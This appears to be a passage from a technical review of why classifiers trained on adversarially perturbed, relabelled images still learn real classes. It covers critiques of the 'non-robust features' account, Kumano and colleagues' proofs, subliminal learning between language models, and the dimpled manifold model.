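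Engstrom and colleagues also consider whether the new classifier could recover the first one even if the perturbations contained no useful features. Enough examples that agree with a classifier might determine what it is, much as a set of labelled points narrows down the position of a straight boundary between them.

Engstrom and colleagues' first answer is that deep networks are too flexible for one to be copied from its labels on the training images. They cite the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. For large neural networks, it is greater than the number of training images, so two networks can agree on all of those images and differ elsewhere. Engstrom and colleagues also cite Milli and colleagues, who couldn't reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

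This answer is weak because, although a network could fit the labels without resembling the first classifier, ordinary training isn't equally likely to produce every network that fits. A network trained on pictures of clothes labelled by Wallace's digit classifier gained most of that classifier's ability, even though many other networks could have fitted the same labels.

Their second answer is stronger. It uses Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool only one network. The labels of those images agreed with the first classifier's decisions almost as often as the labels of ordinary PGD images did, yet new classifiers learned almost nothing useful from them, even with random targets. So labels that agree with the first classifier's decisions are not enough for a new network to recover that classifier.

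This evidence is limited too, because the flips and crops common in training mostly undo these perturbations. Crawford and colleagues also think that quirks and useful features probably lie on a continuous spectrum. If so, Nakkiran's perturbations may differ from ordinary ones only in degree.

### Is distillation a rival explanation?

Distillation and useful features could both explain the accuracy, because distillation concerns how the information reached the new classifier and the feature account concerns what that information was. The new classifier may have learned a pattern from the first one that also helps distinguish real cats from real dogs.

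We can't tell from distillation alone which patterns the new classifier learned. With random targets, those patterns could include robust features that leaked into the images, so Goh's and Wallace's objections can both apply. With deterministic targets, a copy that relied on robust features would fail on clean photographs, so it is hard to explain the 43.7% accuracy by distillation unless the copy learned non-robust features.

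Perturbations made with ordinary PGD often fool networks that never trained on the first classifier's images. This transfer is further evidence that the perturbations contain more than a record of one network's decisions, though similarities in the networks' designs and training methods may explain part of it.

Wallace's criticism does help explain the 2019 result. The first classifier had learned what cats look like from 5,000 correctly labelled photographs of them, and the perturbations passed on part of this to the new classifier, so it didn't learn about cats from wrong labels alone. Wallace also showed that networks can learn real classes from several kinds of data that people would find meaningless, and Engstrom and colleagues accept this.

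### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a related effect in language models, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquires the preference and names the cat as its favourite animal.

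In subliminal learning, as in the relabelling experiment, a network (the student) learns something that people can't see in data produced by a trained network (the teacher). But the original experiments on subliminal learning worked only when teacher and student started from the same model. Ilyas and colleagues gave the new classifier random starting weights, and sometimes a different architecture from the first classifier's.

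The difference is clearer in a version with handwritten digits, where the teacher has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that its training ignores. The student starts from the teacher's starting weights and learns only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classifies more than half of the MNIST test digits correctly, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). In experiments with this kind of set-up, Li, Ying and colleagues found that shared starting weights are a strict requirement (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026).

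A short calculation shows why they help. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's weights during its training. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the extra outputs. If the student starts where the teacher did, and $\Delta$ is small, the student's first training step with learning rate $\eta$ is about $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

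$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore move partly in the same direction as the teacher's did, which also affects the digit outputs. Li and colleagues derive a similar result for the digit outputs themselves. The approximation requires the two networks to have nearly the same weights, which they do not if they start from different random weights.

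This is much closer to copying weights, which Engstrom and colleagues ruled out for the relabelled images. Wallace's Fashion-MNIST experiment worked with new starting weights, probably because the student trained on the digit classes directly. In the version with extra outputs, the student's digit outputs are not trained, so they are useful only if the rest of the network changes in a way that suits their starting weights.

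*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the link between a preference and the numbers depends on internal structures that a student must share with its teacher. Networks with different starting weights would share these structures only if training on similar data produced them. This seems to happen with ordinary adversarial perturbations, since separately trained image classifiers respond to many of the same ones.

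More recent experiments show that subliminal learning can also work without a shared starting point, but much less strongly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used number sequences to transfer animal preferences between small language models. They counted how many students became more likely to name the animal than every control student. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students met this criterion, and their median increase in probability was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the original training data both differed, 19% met it, and the median increase was 0.8 points. Some preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures.

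## Why can a network learn the right classes from wrong labels?

A simple network trains by adding its training images to its weights, with signs that depend on their labels. An attack on that network shifts a photograph along a blend of those training images, toward the class the attacker chose. The shift therefore matches the new label even when the visible object doesn't. If the new labels are random, the objects largely cancel out when a new classifier trains on the shifted photographs, and the blend remains in its weights.

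Kumano and colleagues proved a version of this argument for training images that barely resemble each other. A later proof, in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), works for any images but only for very wide networks. Both proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1.

### A boundary made of training images

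Let $x_n$ be the $n$-th of $N$ training images, written as a list of $d$ numbers, and let $y_n$ be its correct label. The inner product $\langle x, z\rangle$ multiplies two images $x$ and $z$ value by value and adds up the results. It is large when the images have similar patterns and zero when they are orthogonal, meaning that they share no pattern in this sense.

The network in the orthogonal-image proof is

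$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\phi(\langle w_j, x\rangle).$$

Each of the $m$ hidden neurons takes the dot product of the image with the neuron's weights $w_j$. The function $\phi$, a leaky ReLU, leaves positive results unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training changes only the $w_j$, so the output weights $a_j$ stay at $+1/\sqrt{m}$ for half of the neurons and $-1/\sqrt{m}$ for the other half. The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class.

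Training on $x_n$ changes each $w_j$ by some multiple of $x_n$. After any number of steps, $w_j$ is therefore its random starting value plus a weighted sum of training images. With a logistic or exponential loss, the weights keep growing, so the starting value eventually stops mattering. Kumano and colleagues use a theorem by Frei and colleagues that describes the end of this process. After unlimited training in infinitely small steps, $f$ predicts the same class as the linear function

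$$F(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle.$$

The weights $\lambda_n$ are positive and stay within fixed bounds, so no single image dominates. In effect, the network classifies a new image $z$ by whether it more closely resembles the +1 images or the −1 images.

The theorem requires the training images to be nearly orthogonal, and real photographs don't come close to meeting this condition. If all the images have the same length, the cosine of the angle between any two can be at most $\gamma^3/(3N)$. For 50,000 images this is less than 1/150,000, while two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 1/55.

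### Every perturbation points along the same sum

Suppose an attacker wants to push $x_n$ toward the target label $t_n$, again +1 or −1, with a budget of $\varepsilon$. Kumano and colleagues let the attack work on $F$ instead of $f$. Because $F$ is linear, the most efficient direction is the same for every image:

$$q = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k\, y_k\, x_k, \qquad \eta_n = \varepsilon\, t_n \frac{q}{\|q\|}.$$

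All the perturbations $\eta_n$ are therefore identical except for their sign. The vector $q$ is a template formed by adding the +1 images and subtracting the −1 images. Since the images are nearly orthogonal, they don't cancel out in this sum, and each training image's inner product with $q$ still has the correct sign.

Other attacks produce variations on this template. Attacking $f$ directly produces one blend for the +1 images and a slightly different one for the −1 images. If the number of values the attack can change is limited, it uses only the largest entries of $q$, and under an $\ell_\infty$ limit it uses only the signs of $q$'s entries.

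### Visible objects and perturbations in the new classifier

The new classifier trains on the images $x_n + \eta_n$ with the labels $t_n$. If these images are nearly orthogonal too, the same theorem applies, with new weights $\mu_n$. Its boundary is

$$\sum_{n} \mu_n t_n \Big\langle x_n + \varepsilon t_n \frac{q}{\|q\|},\, z\Big\rangle.$$

The target label appears twice in the part that comes from the perturbation, and $t_n \cdot t_n = 1$ for either label. Dividing by the sum of the weights, and using $\langle q, z\rangle = F(z)$, gives

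$$G(z) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_n \mu_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \mu_n}}_{\text{visible term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\|q\|}}_{\text{perturbation term}}.$$

The perturbation term is the first classifier's boundary multiplied by a positive number, so it always favours the class the first classifier would predict. The visible term comes from the original pictures with their new labels. The new classifier makes the same prediction as the first whenever the perturbation term is larger than the visible term.

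To compare the two terms, suppose every image has length about $\sqrt{d}$. Then $\lambda_n$ and $\mu_n$ are about $1/d$, and $\|q\|$ is about $\sqrt{N/d}$. Let the budget be of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, the largest that the proof allows. A typical test image slightly resembles many training images, with inner products of about $d/\sqrt{N}$.

Each training image then contributes about $1/\sqrt{N}$ to $F(z)$. Kumano and colleagues assume these contributions mostly have the same sign, as they should if $z$ resembles its own class more than the other. The $N$ contributions add up to about $\sqrt{N}$, which makes the perturbation term about $d/\sqrt{N}$.

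The contributions to the visible term are just as large, but random labels give them random signs. The sum of $N$ random signs is typically about $\sqrt{N}$, so the contributions add up to about 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights, about $N/d$, makes the visible term about $d/N$. Ignoring constants, the perturbation term is $\sqrt{N}$ times as large, or about 100 times for 10,000 images.

With deterministic targets, the signs aren't random, and the visible term can also reach $d/\sqrt{N}$. The growth rates then don't determine which term is larger.

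### Test images that are exceptions

The argument can fail for a test image that is nearly identical to a few training images and hardly resembles the rest. If $z$ is the training image $x_1$, one large contribution dominates each sum, and averaging over random signs no longer helps. Both terms are then of order $d/N$, so the wrong label on $x_1$ can determine the answer.

A test image is an exception only if its inner product with at least one training image is of order $d$ and its inner products with all the others add up to no more than order $d$. For any other test image, the new classifier has at least a 99.99% probability of agreeing with the first one as $N$ and $d$ grow without limit. Kumano and colleagues expect exceptions to be rare because test sets normally contain few near copies of training images.

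The theorem guarantees only that the new classifier agrees with the first one. The new classifier therefore also reproduces the first one's mistakes, and its accuracy can be high only if the first classifier was accurate.

### A test on synthetic noise

Kumano and colleagues also prove a version in which the attacker perturbs random noise instead of the training images. This version doesn't need the assumption about signs, and it has no such class of exceptions because the noise is unrelated to the test images. But it requires $d > N_{adv}^2$, where $N_{adv}$ is the number of perturbed noise images.

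The basic run of the two-class noise experiment doesn't meet this condition, although its new classifier recovered 99% of the memorised labels. The run had $N$ = 1,000 original images, $N_{adv}$ = 10,000 perturbed ones, $d$ = 10,000 values per image and a budget of 0.78, but the theorem would require more than 100 million values per image. The original images also aren't close enough to orthogonal, because the cosines between them are typically about 0.01 and the limit is below 0.0004.

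Splitting the boundary into two terms still explains this result. Suppose all images have equal weight and all values are uniform between −1 and 1. For an original image, the perturbation term averages $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/(3N)}$ on the correct side, and the other images in the template make it vary by about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$. The visible term averages zero and varies by about $\sqrt{d}/(3\sqrt{N_{adv}})$. The expected accuracy is therefore

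$$P\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d/N}}{\sqrt{1 + d/(3N_{adv}\,\varepsilon^2)}}\right),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $s$. The table compares this rough prediction with the measured accuracies.

| Change to the basic run | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 values per image | 80% | 83% |
| 500 values per image | 69% | 76% |
| 100 values per image | 63% | 62% |
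| 5,000 original images | 90% | 87% |
| 10,000 original images | 80% | 79% |
| 100 perturbed images | 65% | 66% |
| Budget of 0.1 | 67% | 71% |

The prediction is within a few points except at 500 values per image. The two-term description evidently works well beyond the theorem's conditions, at least for noise and a small network. According to the formula, more original images lower the accuracy because each one makes up a smaller part of the template.

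The attack that limits the number of changed values also worked on this noise. Changing 5% of the values gave 93% accuracy, and changing only ten of the 10,000 gave 64%.

### The budget limit and flipped labels

The orthogonality condition also applies to the perturbed images. They all contain the same template, so a larger perturbation budget makes them more alike, and the condition therefore limits the budget to order $\sqrt{d/N}$. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is unrealistic because practical budgets grow like $\sqrt{d}$.

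The constants in their condition tighten the limit further, to a budget below $R/(18\sqrt{N})$, where $R$ is the length of the longest image. A CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 55.4, so the budget for $N = 50{,}000$ images would have to be below 0.014, while Ilyas and colleagues used 0.5.

Suppose the training images are exactly orthogonal and of equal length $R$, with equally many in each class, so that all the weights are equal. The attack then changes the first classifier's prediction on a training image only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds $R/\sqrt{N}$, which is at least 18 times what the theorem allows. The theorem therefore covers only perturbations too weak to change the first classifier's predictions on its own training images. The template is a robust feature on those images, and the new classifier learns through robust feature leakage.

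Flipped labels, the two-class version of deterministic targets, have the same threshold. With $t_n = -y_n$, the visible term in the symmetrical case is the perturbation term's exact opposite in direction, and the boundary becomes

$$G(z) = \Big(\varepsilon - \frac{R}{\sqrt{N}}\Big)\frac{F(z)}{\|q\|}.$$

For any budget the theorem allows, the bracket is negative, so the new classifier contradicts the first one on every image. The averaging rule in the two-feature example failed the same way.

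In an appendix, Kumano and colleagues put their added assumption for flipped labels into a formula. With each image split into a robust and a non-robust part, $x_n = x_n^{rob} + x_n^{non}$, the first classifier's boundary contains only the non-robust parts:

$$F(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n^{non}, z\rangle.$$

They then consider a test image built only from non-robust parts. For this image, they put the size of $F(z)$ at order $\sqrt{N}$ and the corresponding sum from the mislabelled images at order 1, so the perturbations should outweigh the mislabelled images when $N$ is large.

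The paper doesn't derive the order-1 estimate, and it appears to be wrong. The mislabelled images also contain the non-robust parts, now with flipped labels, so their sum should also be of order $\sqrt{N}$ and point the other way. A real test image would also have a robust part, which would strengthen the opposition. The appendix therefore doesn't explain why deterministic targets worked in 2019.

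### Wide networks and lazy training

The wide-network proof drops the requirement of orthogonal images. It also allows any budget, any training time, an ordinary ReLU ($\gamma = 0$) and a trainable bias $a_i$ for each neuron:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i\,\phi(\langle v_i, x\rangle + a_i).$$

The weights $v_i$ and the biases start at random values and change during training. The output weights $\alpha_i$ are also random, with typical size $1/\sqrt{m}$, but stay fixed. The attack takes a single gradient step of length $\varepsilon$. The first classifier trains for a time $T_f$ and the new one for a time $T_g$, where time is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

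The proof uses lazy training, in which the weights of each neuron barely move. The small factor $\alpha_i$ appears in the gradient for $v_i$, so training changes a neuron's response $\langle v_i, z\rangle$ by at most about $dT_f/\sqrt{m}$. The response starts at about 1, so if $m$ is much larger than $d^2T_f^2$, almost no neuron's response changes sign during training. The network can still learn because many small changes add up in its output.

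Since almost no neuron switches, the slope of $\phi$ at each neuron stays the same, and the effect of training becomes a simple sum. Kumano and colleagues state their main results for the loss $-y f(x)$, under which every image pushes equally hard throughout training. Apart from the random starting output, the trained network is then

$$f(z) \approx \frac{T_f}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n\,\Phi(x_n, z)\,\langle x_n, z\rangle.$$

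The factor $\Phi(x_n, z)$ is the average product of a random neuron's slopes for the two images. With an ordinary ReLU, each slope is 0 or 1, so $\Phi$ is the share of random neurons that are active for both images. It is always positive and is larger for similar images.

### The direction theorem

The gradient of this network gives the direction of the perturbation $r_n$. Apart from the sign set by the target, it is parallel to

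$$\frac{T_f}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n, x_k)\,x_k + \xi_n, \qquad \|\xi_n\| = \tilde{O}(1).$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ means "at most of this order", ignoring constants and logarithms. The sum is again a blend of training images, each with the sign of its correct label. But the blend now differs between perturbed images, because training images similar to $x_n$ count more.

The remainder $\xi_n$ comes mainly from the first classifier's random starting weights and contains no class information. Its length stays bounded, while the sum can grow to about $T_f\sqrt{d}$. Larger images and longer training can therefore align the perturbation more closely with the blend.

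### When the two classifiers agree

The new classifier is also a sum over its training images. Inserting the perturbations into that sum makes the target labels cancel, as in the orthogonal-image proof. Two functions then decide the outcome for a test image $z$:

$$\hat f(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n y_n\Phi(x_n,z)\langle x_n,z\rangle,$$

$$\hat g(z) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_n \Phi(x_n^{adv},z)\sum_k y_k\Phi(x_n,x_k)\langle x_k,z\rangle.$$

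Here $\hat f$ is what the first classifier learned, $\hat g$ is what the new one learned from the perturbations, and $x_n^{adv}$ is the perturbed image. With randomly drawn targets, the two classifiers predict the same class with high probability if three conditions hold:

$$|\hat f(z)| > \tilde{O}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{T_f}\Big),$$

$$|\hat g(z)| > \tilde{O}\Bigg(\frac{1}{T_f} + \frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\bigg(\frac{1}{T_g} + \frac{\sqrt{\sum_n(\langle x_n,z\rangle+1)^2}}{N}\bigg)\Bigg),$$

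$$\operatorname{sgn}\hat f(z) = \operatorname{sgn}\hat g(z).$$

The two inequalities are margin conditions that keep $z$ away from the decision boundaries. For the first classifier, what it learned must outweigh the output of its random starting weights and some smaller errors. For the new classifier, the signal from the perturbations must outweigh the remainder $\xi_n$, the output of its own random starting weights and the effect of the mislabelled pictures. The square root represents the pictures' effect, which stays small because random labels make their contributions partly cancel.

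The equation is the agreement condition, which requires the two blends to favour the same class. It is certain to hold if

$$\frac{\big|\sum_n y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle\big|}{\max_x \sum_n \lambda(x_n,x)\,|\langle x_n,z\rangle|} > \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

The factor $\lambda(x_n,x)$, where $x$ is any training image or $z$, lies between 0.34 and 1. If the slope $\gamma$ is 0.5 and all the inner products are equally large, it is enough that more than two thirds of the training images favour the same class for $z$.

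Raw photographs can easily fail this test. If no pixel value is negative, every inner product is positive or zero, and the terms in the numerator may nearly cancel when the classes are equally large. Failing the test doesn't prove disagreement, but it means the agreement condition must be checked directly.

The theorem also shows what each quantity contributes:

| Increase in | Benefit | What remains |
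|---|---|---|
| Values per image, $d$ | The learned signals can grow in proportion to $d$ | The mislabelled pictures also matter more, and the network must be wider |
| Training images, $N$ | Random labels cancel the visible objects better | The effects of the random starting weights |
| Budget, $\varepsilon$ | The perturbations outweigh the pictures and the new classifier's starting output | The remainder $\xi_n$ in each perturbation |
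| Training times, $T_f$ and $T_g$ | The starting weights matter less | The mislabelled pictures, and the required width grows with the square of the total time |

If $\hat g(z)$ and the inner products are as large as possible, of order $d$, the mislabelled pictures alone require a budget above the order of $\sqrt{d/N}$. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this is about 0.25, ignoring constants and logarithms. The orthogonal-image proof requires a budget below that order, so the two proofs largely cover different cases.

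### Experiments with narrow networks

Kumano and colleagues tested the wide-network theory on synthetic images whose values came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other. They used 1,000 images with 100 values each and a network with only 100 neurons. The new classifier, trained on the perturbations alone, recovered the original classes better as the number of values per image increased.

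The width condition grows with $d^2$, which is 10,000 here before the factor for training time. A network with 100 neurons is much narrower than that, so the condition is probably far stricter than necessary.

Training on complete perturbed images required larger perturbations, as the theory predicts. For the two shifted classes, Kumano and colleagues raised the average change per value from 0.001 to 0.01 and used 10,000 images with 5,000 values each. For pure noise with random labels, they raised it from 0.001 to 0.1. They also tried several learning rates and reported the best result, so their curves show the best case rather than typical performance.

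### Deeper networks and deterministic targets

The 2019 experiments used 50-layer networks and up to ten classes. In both proofs, the perturbations are pixel-by-pixel blends of whole training images. A deep network can respond to an ear or a texture wherever it appears in an image, and an attack can exploit that response. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of shallow networks leaves out such higher-level features.

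Other theory of adversarial examples concerns how easily perturbations fool a network, not what a new classifier can learn from them. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that a single gradient step of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ can fool two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. If images have a length of about $\sqrt d$, the step is of order 1, a size the wide-network theorem allows, so that theorem can cover perturbations that fool the first classifier. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* studies vulnerability in convolutional networks, which include ResNets.

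The general version of the wide-network theorem allows any rule for choosing targets, but it gives no useful guarantee in the deterministic case. With flipped labels, the contributions of the pictures no longer cancel as $N$ grows, and the theorem's condition multiplies them by $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$, which is about 110 for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5. The signal from the perturbations is unlikely to be that much stronger than the signal from the pictures.

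A proof for deterministic targets would have to show, from the way networks train, that a deep network gives more weight to the faint template than to the visible object when both predict the same label.

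## Do the results require non-robust features as their explanation?

The results require only that the perturbations contained information about the real classes, since the new classifiers could not have scored as they did without it. The deterministic-target result on CIFAR-10 also makes it unlikely that this information consisted mainly of patterns people can see. Whether to call it "useful, non-robust features" of the photographs depends on a definition that critics have shown to be very loose. Two later accounts explain the same accuracies differently, one by the shape of decision boundaries and the other by how networks store what they learn.

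### From test accuracy to non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use a test score to argue for an explanation of why adversarial examples exist, and the later steps of their argument are weaker than the earlier ones. There is good evidence that the new classifiers learned about the real classes from the perturbations, because they could not have learned this from the visible objects.

The claim that the useful patterns are non-robust is less secure. With random targets, robust feature leakage could account for some of the accuracy, and in the theorem for nearly orthogonal images it accounts for all of it. The claim is much more secure with deterministic targets, because the leaked patterns are too weak to outweigh the visible objects.

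Ilyas and colleagues then conclude that the patterns belong to the photographs, and that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on these patterns. The first classifier does respond to the patterns, or the attack would not have added them. But some attacks exploit only the quirks of one network. And two networks may respond to the same pattern because they have similar designs as well as because of the photographs.

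### What the 2019 paper did not claim

The paper's title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, is stronger than the position its authors defend. In their reply to critics, Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that such examples result purely from the data set.

Nakkiran built a simple example of a bug. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and became vulnerable by memorising the wrong labels.

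Engstrom and colleagues accept this example but hold that removing such bugs would not remove adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues later found evidence for this using sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The training removed many of the bugs. With an attack budget of 3/255, the share of successful attacks that barely affected other networks fell from about 40% to 16%. Most of the vulnerability remained, however. Accuracy under the attack rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%, and the average $\ell_2$ change needed to alter patterns that several networks use stayed at 0.38.

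Engstrom and colleagues claim that the data contribute to the vulnerability, though they say that photographs may contain useful non-robust features that only some architectures can learn. Ilyas and colleagues applied their hidden-layer method to a robust classifier to build a training set that contains mainly the patterns such a classifier uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a partly robust network, so changing only the data reduced the vulnerability.

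That robustness is limited. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network trained on the robust set was 42.2% accurate under attack at a budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training on the original photographs. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most successful attacks at 8/255 again changed patterns that similarly trained networks share. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the data don't determine which features a network uses, because features also depend on how the network processes an image. This agrees with the disclaimer, but makes it harder to treat non-robust features as properties of the photographs alone.

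### Problems with the definition

Under the formal definition, a feature can be any function that turns an image into a number, so the first classifier's own score is a feature. With two classes, the score agrees with the correct class on most clean images, and an attack reverses it. The score is therefore a useful, non-robust feature, and so is the score of every other accurate but vulnerable classifier. The existence of adversarial examples is thus enough to show that useful, non-robust features exist in this formal sense, without any relabelling experiment.

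Nakkiran calls the definition of non-robust features vacuous because every data distribution has such features under it, and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all the data.

Such a twin is easy to construct. Suppose $f(x)$ is +1 when the visible animal is a cat and −1 when it is a dog. The pixel values of an 8-bit photograph are all multiples of 1/255. Let $f'(x)$ equal $f(x)$ when every pixel value is such a multiple, and $-f(x)$ otherwise. The two functions agree on every 8-bit photograph, but an attacker can flip the sign of $f'(x)$ by changing one pixel value by a thousandth of its range.

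In 2019, Goh described a different problem case, in which a useful robust feature is added to useless noise. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such sums, but write that the success with deterministic targets rules them out.

That reply depends on how the network trains. Gradient descent from zero weights fails in the two-number example, but a deep network that starts from random weights might reach a solution that also works on clean images.

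Nakkiran's twin is harder to exclude. Suppose the first classifier uses $f'$, and an attacker perturbs dogs into "cats" and cats into "dogs". $f'$ matches every new label on the relabelled images and every correct label on clean images. A new classifier that learned $f'$ would therefore pass the deterministic-target test perfectly, even though the only class information in the photographs is the visible animal. Real networks are unlikely to learn a rule about multiples of 1/255, but they could learn a smoother function, like the one the dimpled manifold model describes, that is right on natural images and gives the opposite label a short distance away from them.

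A narrower definition of non-robust features would help. In their theoretical section, Ilyas and colleagues study two classes of normally distributed points, for which the best classifier is a weighted sum. That classifier is very sensitive in directions where the data vary little. The attacker's budget is the same in every direction, so a small step in a sensitive direction can change the classifier's output a lot. In this setting the vulnerability is a property of the data, and Nakkiran's twin is impossible with a weighted sum. Photographs are far more complicated, and the relabelling experiment does not test whether this mismatch between the data and the attacker's budget also explains what happens with them.

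### An operational reading

We can state the result without these definitions by describing only the procedure. An ordinary network trained from random weights on photographs changed by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm can learn to classify clean photographs, even when the visible objects in the training photographs predict the wrong classes. This description doesn't specify what the patterns look like or whether they would be useful to a different kind of network.

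Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are also useful for training without labels. They built robust and non-robust training sets with the hidden-layer method, then trained networks to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned. For each method, including ordinary training with labels, they compared the result with the same method's result on normal photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 79% for the robust set and 31% for the non-robust one. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training and not truly useful.

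Their result limits what "useful" can mean, but the test put non-robust features at a disadvantage. In these images, the faint pattern matters only because it predicts the label. Training without labels does little to make a network retain the pattern, and the network can do its task with the visible object, which has no connection to the new label. The original definition requires only that a feature correlate with the label, so poor results without labels do not contradict it.

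Non-robust features may also be more recognisable to people than the name suggests. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many of them respond to small but highly predictive parts of robust patterns, such as the nose of a dog or the whiskers of a cat. They report that convolutional networks learn such features and that attacks can exploit them. A perturbation toward "cat" could then add a faint part of a cat that a person would recognise if it were stronger. The deterministic-target result is consistent with this, provided that an attack can reverse the part while leaving the rest of the dog intact.

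### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) explains the relabelling experiment without dividing features into robust and non-robust ones. It starts from the observation that natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. They lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but a description roughly 10 to 100 times smaller still reproduces it well.

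In their model, the decision boundary first moves close to the sheet of images during training, then forms shallow dimples that pass below the images of one class and above those of the other. An attacker can then change the network's answer by pushing an image a short way off the sheet and through the boundary. The push is roughly perpendicular to the sheet, so it looks like noise and not like the target class.

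Shamir and colleagues support the first phase with a measurement on CIFAR-10. The average distance from test images to a ResNet-50's decision boundary fell during the first few training passes and then stopped falling. They also split PGD perturbations into parts parallel and perpendicular to the sheet. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the network's answer, while the parallel part had little effect.

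They apply the model to a two-class version of the relabelling experiment, with cats and guacamole. The table gives heights above or below the sheet, and a network classifies anything above its boundary as "cat".

| | Where the sheet shows cats | Where the sheet shows guacamole |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0 | 0 |
| First classifier's boundary | $-\varepsilon$ | $+\varepsilon$ |
| Perturbed images | $-2\varepsilon$, labelled "guacamole" | $+2\varepsilon$, labelled "cat" |
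| New classifier's boundary | $-\varepsilon$ | $+\varepsilon$ |

The attack pushes each cat image down by $2\varepsilon$, to a distance $\varepsilon$ beyond the first classifier's boundary, and pushes each guacamole image up by the same amount. The perturbed images form a warped sheet. The new classifier's boundary first moves close to this sheet, then bends back by $\varepsilon$ so that every image is on the side that matches its label. It ends up where the first classifier's boundary was. A clean cat image at height 0 lies above this boundary, so the new classifier labels it "cat".

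The weak point is how far the boundary bends back. A flat boundary at height 0 would also separate all the relabelled images, with no dimples and at a distance of $2\varepsilon$ from each instead of $\varepsilon$. But it would run through the clean images and could not classify them reliably, which is the failure that World 1 predicts. The model therefore succeeds with deterministic targets only if training stops bending the boundary back early enough.

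Random targets are harder for this simple picture to explain. With two classes, half of the cat images and half of the guacamole images would go up with the label "cat", and the rest would go down with the label "guacamole". Labels would then depend only on height, not on position on the sheet. The natural boundary is again flat, so the picture implies accuracy near chance, but in the actual experiments random targets gave higher accuracy than deterministic ones.

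Real perturbations are not perfectly perpendicular to the sheet, and this may explain the result. When Shamir and colleagues isolated the part along the sheet, it often resembled the target class. In one attack that changed a classifier's label from plane to ship, this part coloured the grass blue like the sea. A new classifier could learn from such traces, but then the explanation would be leaked or faint features of the target class, not the dimples.

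The most direct published challenge to the dimple model predates it. In 2019, Nakkiran sketched the same geometry but concluded the opposite, that PGD moves images partly along the sheet, which adds real features, and partly off it, which adds nothing that another network can learn. The perturbations that fool only one network were meant to move images off the sheet without moving them along it. They almost always moved images across the first classifier's boundary, so the steps in the table should apply to them too, yet new classifiers learned almost nothing useful from them. The modified attack may also have strengthened patterns of the original class, so this result is strong evidence against the dimple explanation but doesn't refute it.

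Transfer between architectures also remains unexplained. Shamir and colleagues call it the main open problem for their model and hope that the common shape of the sheet will help explain it. A shared sheet would explain why different networks have boundaries close to the same images. But thousands of directions are perpendicular to the sheet, and the model doesn't explain why separate networks would use similar ones. This problem doesn't arise for the new classifier, because its training images were altered in the direction of the first classifier's attack. The model still doesn't explain why architectures that learn more from the relabelled images are also easier to fool.

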